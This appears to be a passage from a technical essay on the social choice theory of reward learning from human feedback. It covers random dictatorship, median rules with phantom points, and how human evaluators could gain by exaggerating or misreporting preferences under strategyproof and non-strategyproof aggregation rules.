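Random dictatorship can exclude a good compromise. Suppose five evaluators have five different favorites, and all rank option M second. Each values their favorite at 1, M at 0.9 and everything else at 0. Random dictatorship never chooses M, and each evaluator's expected value is only 0.2, so all five would rather have M for certain. The rule still satisfies unanimity as defined for lotteries, because each favorite is ranked first on one ballot and so no single option beats it on every ballot.

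If the evaluators all agreed to rank M first, each would get 0.9. But an evaluator who broke the agreement while the others kept it would get $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$, so the agreement is unstable. The same property that makes it safe for each evaluator to report honestly also prevents the group from coordinating on M.

Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategyproof lottery rule always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists. Maximal lotteries do, so they must be open to manipulation. In the earlier example with 25 evaluators, where monotonicity fails, an evaluator whose honest ranking is C, B, A gains by reporting C, A, B. This makes C more likely and A less likely, so the evaluator benefits whatever their utilities are. Nash learning from human feedback, in its ideal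 form, has the same weakness.

Ties cause a further difficulty because the drawn evaluator may have several favorites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, where efficiency is defined by comparing whole lotteries.

### Medians on a single scale

Single-peaked preferences offer the other way to avoid this problem. Suppose five evaluators decide how blunt a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal points are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10.

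| Rule | Honest reports | The evaluator at 7 reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Median with four extra points at 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 4 | 4 |

Exaggerating moves the mean toward the evaluator's ideal but has no effect on the median. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing that the median is strategyproof.

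The median resists lying for a general reason. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts a result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg that a strategyproof rule in effect offers each evaluator a menu that depends only on the other reports, and gives them their favorite item on it. For the evaluator at 7, the other reports are 1, 2, 3 and 10, so the menu under the median runs from 2 to 3. An honest report gets them 3, the closest available point to 7.

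Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the anonymous strategyproof rules that ask evaluators only for their ideal points. Each takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n+1$ fixed points, often called phantoms:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \text{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n+1}).$$

The designer chooses the phantoms before seeing any reports. Unanimity requires at least one phantom at each end of the scale. For example, if the lowest phantom were at 2 and everyone reported 1, the median would be 2. The two phantoms at opposite ends cancel out, so the designer has $n-1$ left to place. Because that is fewer than the number of reports, the result always lies between the lowest and the highest report, and no other point is better for everyone.

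With five evaluators, placing two of the four free phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Placing all four at 0 gives the lowest report, so any evaluator can keep the chatbot from being blunter than they want. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) identifies evenly spaced phantoms, shown in the last row of the table, as the only proportional choice. If three evaluators report 10 and two report 0, this rule returns 6, while the ordinary median returns 10.

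When everyone exaggerates, the mean equals the result the proportional rule gives with honest ballots. The evaluators at 1, 2 and 3 report 0, the other two report 10, and the mean is 4. Nobody can then improve their result by changing their report.

When evaluators honestly estimate one true value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of their reports is less accurate than the mean. A large group needs about 57% more evaluators for its median to be as accurate as a mean. A designer choosing between the two, for example to combine reviewers' scores, has to weigh this loss of accuracy against the risk that evaluators will exaggerate.

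With several scales, taking the median on each one remains strategyproof if evaluators judge the scales separately. But someone might like blunt answers only when they are short. Kim Border and James Jordan showed that if quadratic preferences may include even slight interactions between scales, the only strategyproof rules that choose the evaluators' ideal whenever they all share one are again dictatorships.

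### Exaggeration in reward learning

Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators can also misreport by choosing their preferred answer more consistently than their rewards imply. If an evaluator's reward for answer A is 1 point higher than for answer B, the model gives them a 73% chance of choosing A. Suppose five evaluators each compare the two answers 100 times. If this evaluator chooses A every time, A's share of the pooled labels rises by 5.4 percentage points. A language model that answers with the fitted probabilities then gives answer A that much more often.

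Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version for linear rewards. They assume that all evaluators label the same mix of comparisons and that this mix matches the one the system encounters in use. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator always gains by multiplying their reported preferences by a number above 1, and gains more with a larger number. If evaluators always choose the answer they prefer, their labels don't show how strongly they prefer it, so they can't exaggerate that strength, and pooled training becomes strategyproof.

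This differs from the Borda example, where evaluators with perfectly consistent labels gain by lying about B and C, because the two systems use the reward differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that keeps choosing between pairs of options, using the fitted probabilities. A false label for C over B makes that system choose C over B more often, which hurts the liar. In the Borda example, the system always gives the response with the highest reward, so it never has to choose between B and C. Developers usually train language models toward high-reward responses, so a deployed chatbot is probably closer to the Borda case.

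It's also debatable whether this kind of exaggeration is dishonest. An annotator who always picks the answer they prefer may look like someone with very strong preferences, but they haven't lied about which answer is better. If everybody does this, the labels no longer carry any information about how strong the preferences are. If each evaluator also supplies the same share of the labels on every comparison, the system's choices have the same average effect as random dictatorship.

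Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare random dictatorship would lose on real choices. They fitted a linear reward to each person's comparisons and compared random dictatorship with the system that maximizes the sum of these rewards. The majority margin in the table is the average difference between the shares of people who chose each option in a comparison.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
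|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. These figures depend on the scale of the fitted rewards, which makes people who choose consistently appear to have a lot at stake. Even so, the losses are far smaller than in the worst case, where random dictatorship can lose nearly all the available welfare because a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

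### The cost of strategyproof learning

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators who can lie about any feature as well as exaggerate. In one example, evaluator 1 cares only about the first of two features and evaluator 2 only about the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer $b$ has (3/4, 0). A system that adds up the two rewards chooses $a$, which gives evaluator 1 a reward of 1/2. If evaluator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), the system chooses $b$ and evaluator 1 gets 3/4. Total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

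Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single evaluator makes the system switch from an excellent answer to a nearly worthless one by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Preventing all such lies can also greatly reduce welfare. The paper proves that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare with $k$ evaluators. The proof uses the compromise problem that also affects random dictatorship, in which every evaluator has a different favorite but values a common second choice almost as much. The second choice is then worth nearly $k$ in total, while each favorite is worth about 1. The abstract says that any strategyproof method "must perform" $k$ times worse than the best policy, but the theorem concerns only the worst case. In the chatbot data, which had 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship lost 26% of the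 welfare, compared with more than 99.9% in the worst case.

Their own method leaves evaluators a small incentive to lie. It estimates each evaluator's weights from their labels, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy with the best result after allowing for estimation error. They assume that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Each feature is then a separate decision, so lying about one can't gain anything on another. With enough varied labels, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of labels per evaluator, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The assumption about features is strong, since a chatbot can hardly give more detail without also giving longer answers.

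The median can also violate unanimity, even with perfect estimates. The three evaluators from the discussion of remedies have weights (4, −1, −2), (−2, 4, −1) and (−1, −2, 4). The median weight on every feature is −1, because two evaluators mildly want less of it and outvote the one who strongly wants more. If each feature can range from −1 to 1, the method sets all three to −1 and every evaluator gets a reward of −1, even though setting them all to 1 would give every evaluator a reward of 1.

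Adding evaluators wouldn't necessarily help. If each of these weight vectors belongs to a third of a large population, the median weight stays at −1 while the mean is 1/3. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of evaluators and labels grow, but their proof assumes that the median approaches the mean. That assumption holds for symmetric distributions of weights but not for skewed ones like this.

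Random dictatorship gives the three evaluators an average reward of −1/3 each, so it also leaves everyone worse off than setting all the features to 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues call both random dictatorship and voting separately on each comparison "unanimous", but their definition applies only when evaluators have identical preferences.

### Do evaluators actually misreport?

Research on strategyproof reward learning shows what evaluators could gain by lying, but it doesn't show that they lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might distort their answers to promote their own views, but give no recorded case. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices and treat them as honest.

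Strategic lies are hard to detect because they can look like honest labels. The ranking A, C, B is a lie in the Borda example, but another evaluator could hold it sincerely. Inconsistent labels don't prove lying either, since they may come from carelessness or the lack of a real preference, and a competent liar may be unusually consistent.

A crowdworker who will never use the model has little reason to steer it, and one person among hundreds usually has little influence. Misreporting is a bigger concern when a few annotators supply most of the labels, when reviewers compete with the authors they judge, or when a company can organize votes for its own model.

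Crowdworkers have a different reason to misreport if developers select them or weight their answers by how often they agree with the researchers or with one another. Workers who want to keep the job may then choose the answer they expect others to choose. A strategyproof rule wouldn't prevent this, because it only removes the incentive to misreport in order to change the system's output. Developers could test for both kinds of misreporting by randomly varying what evaluators believe their answers will affect, such as the model's behavior or their own pay, and comparing the labels.
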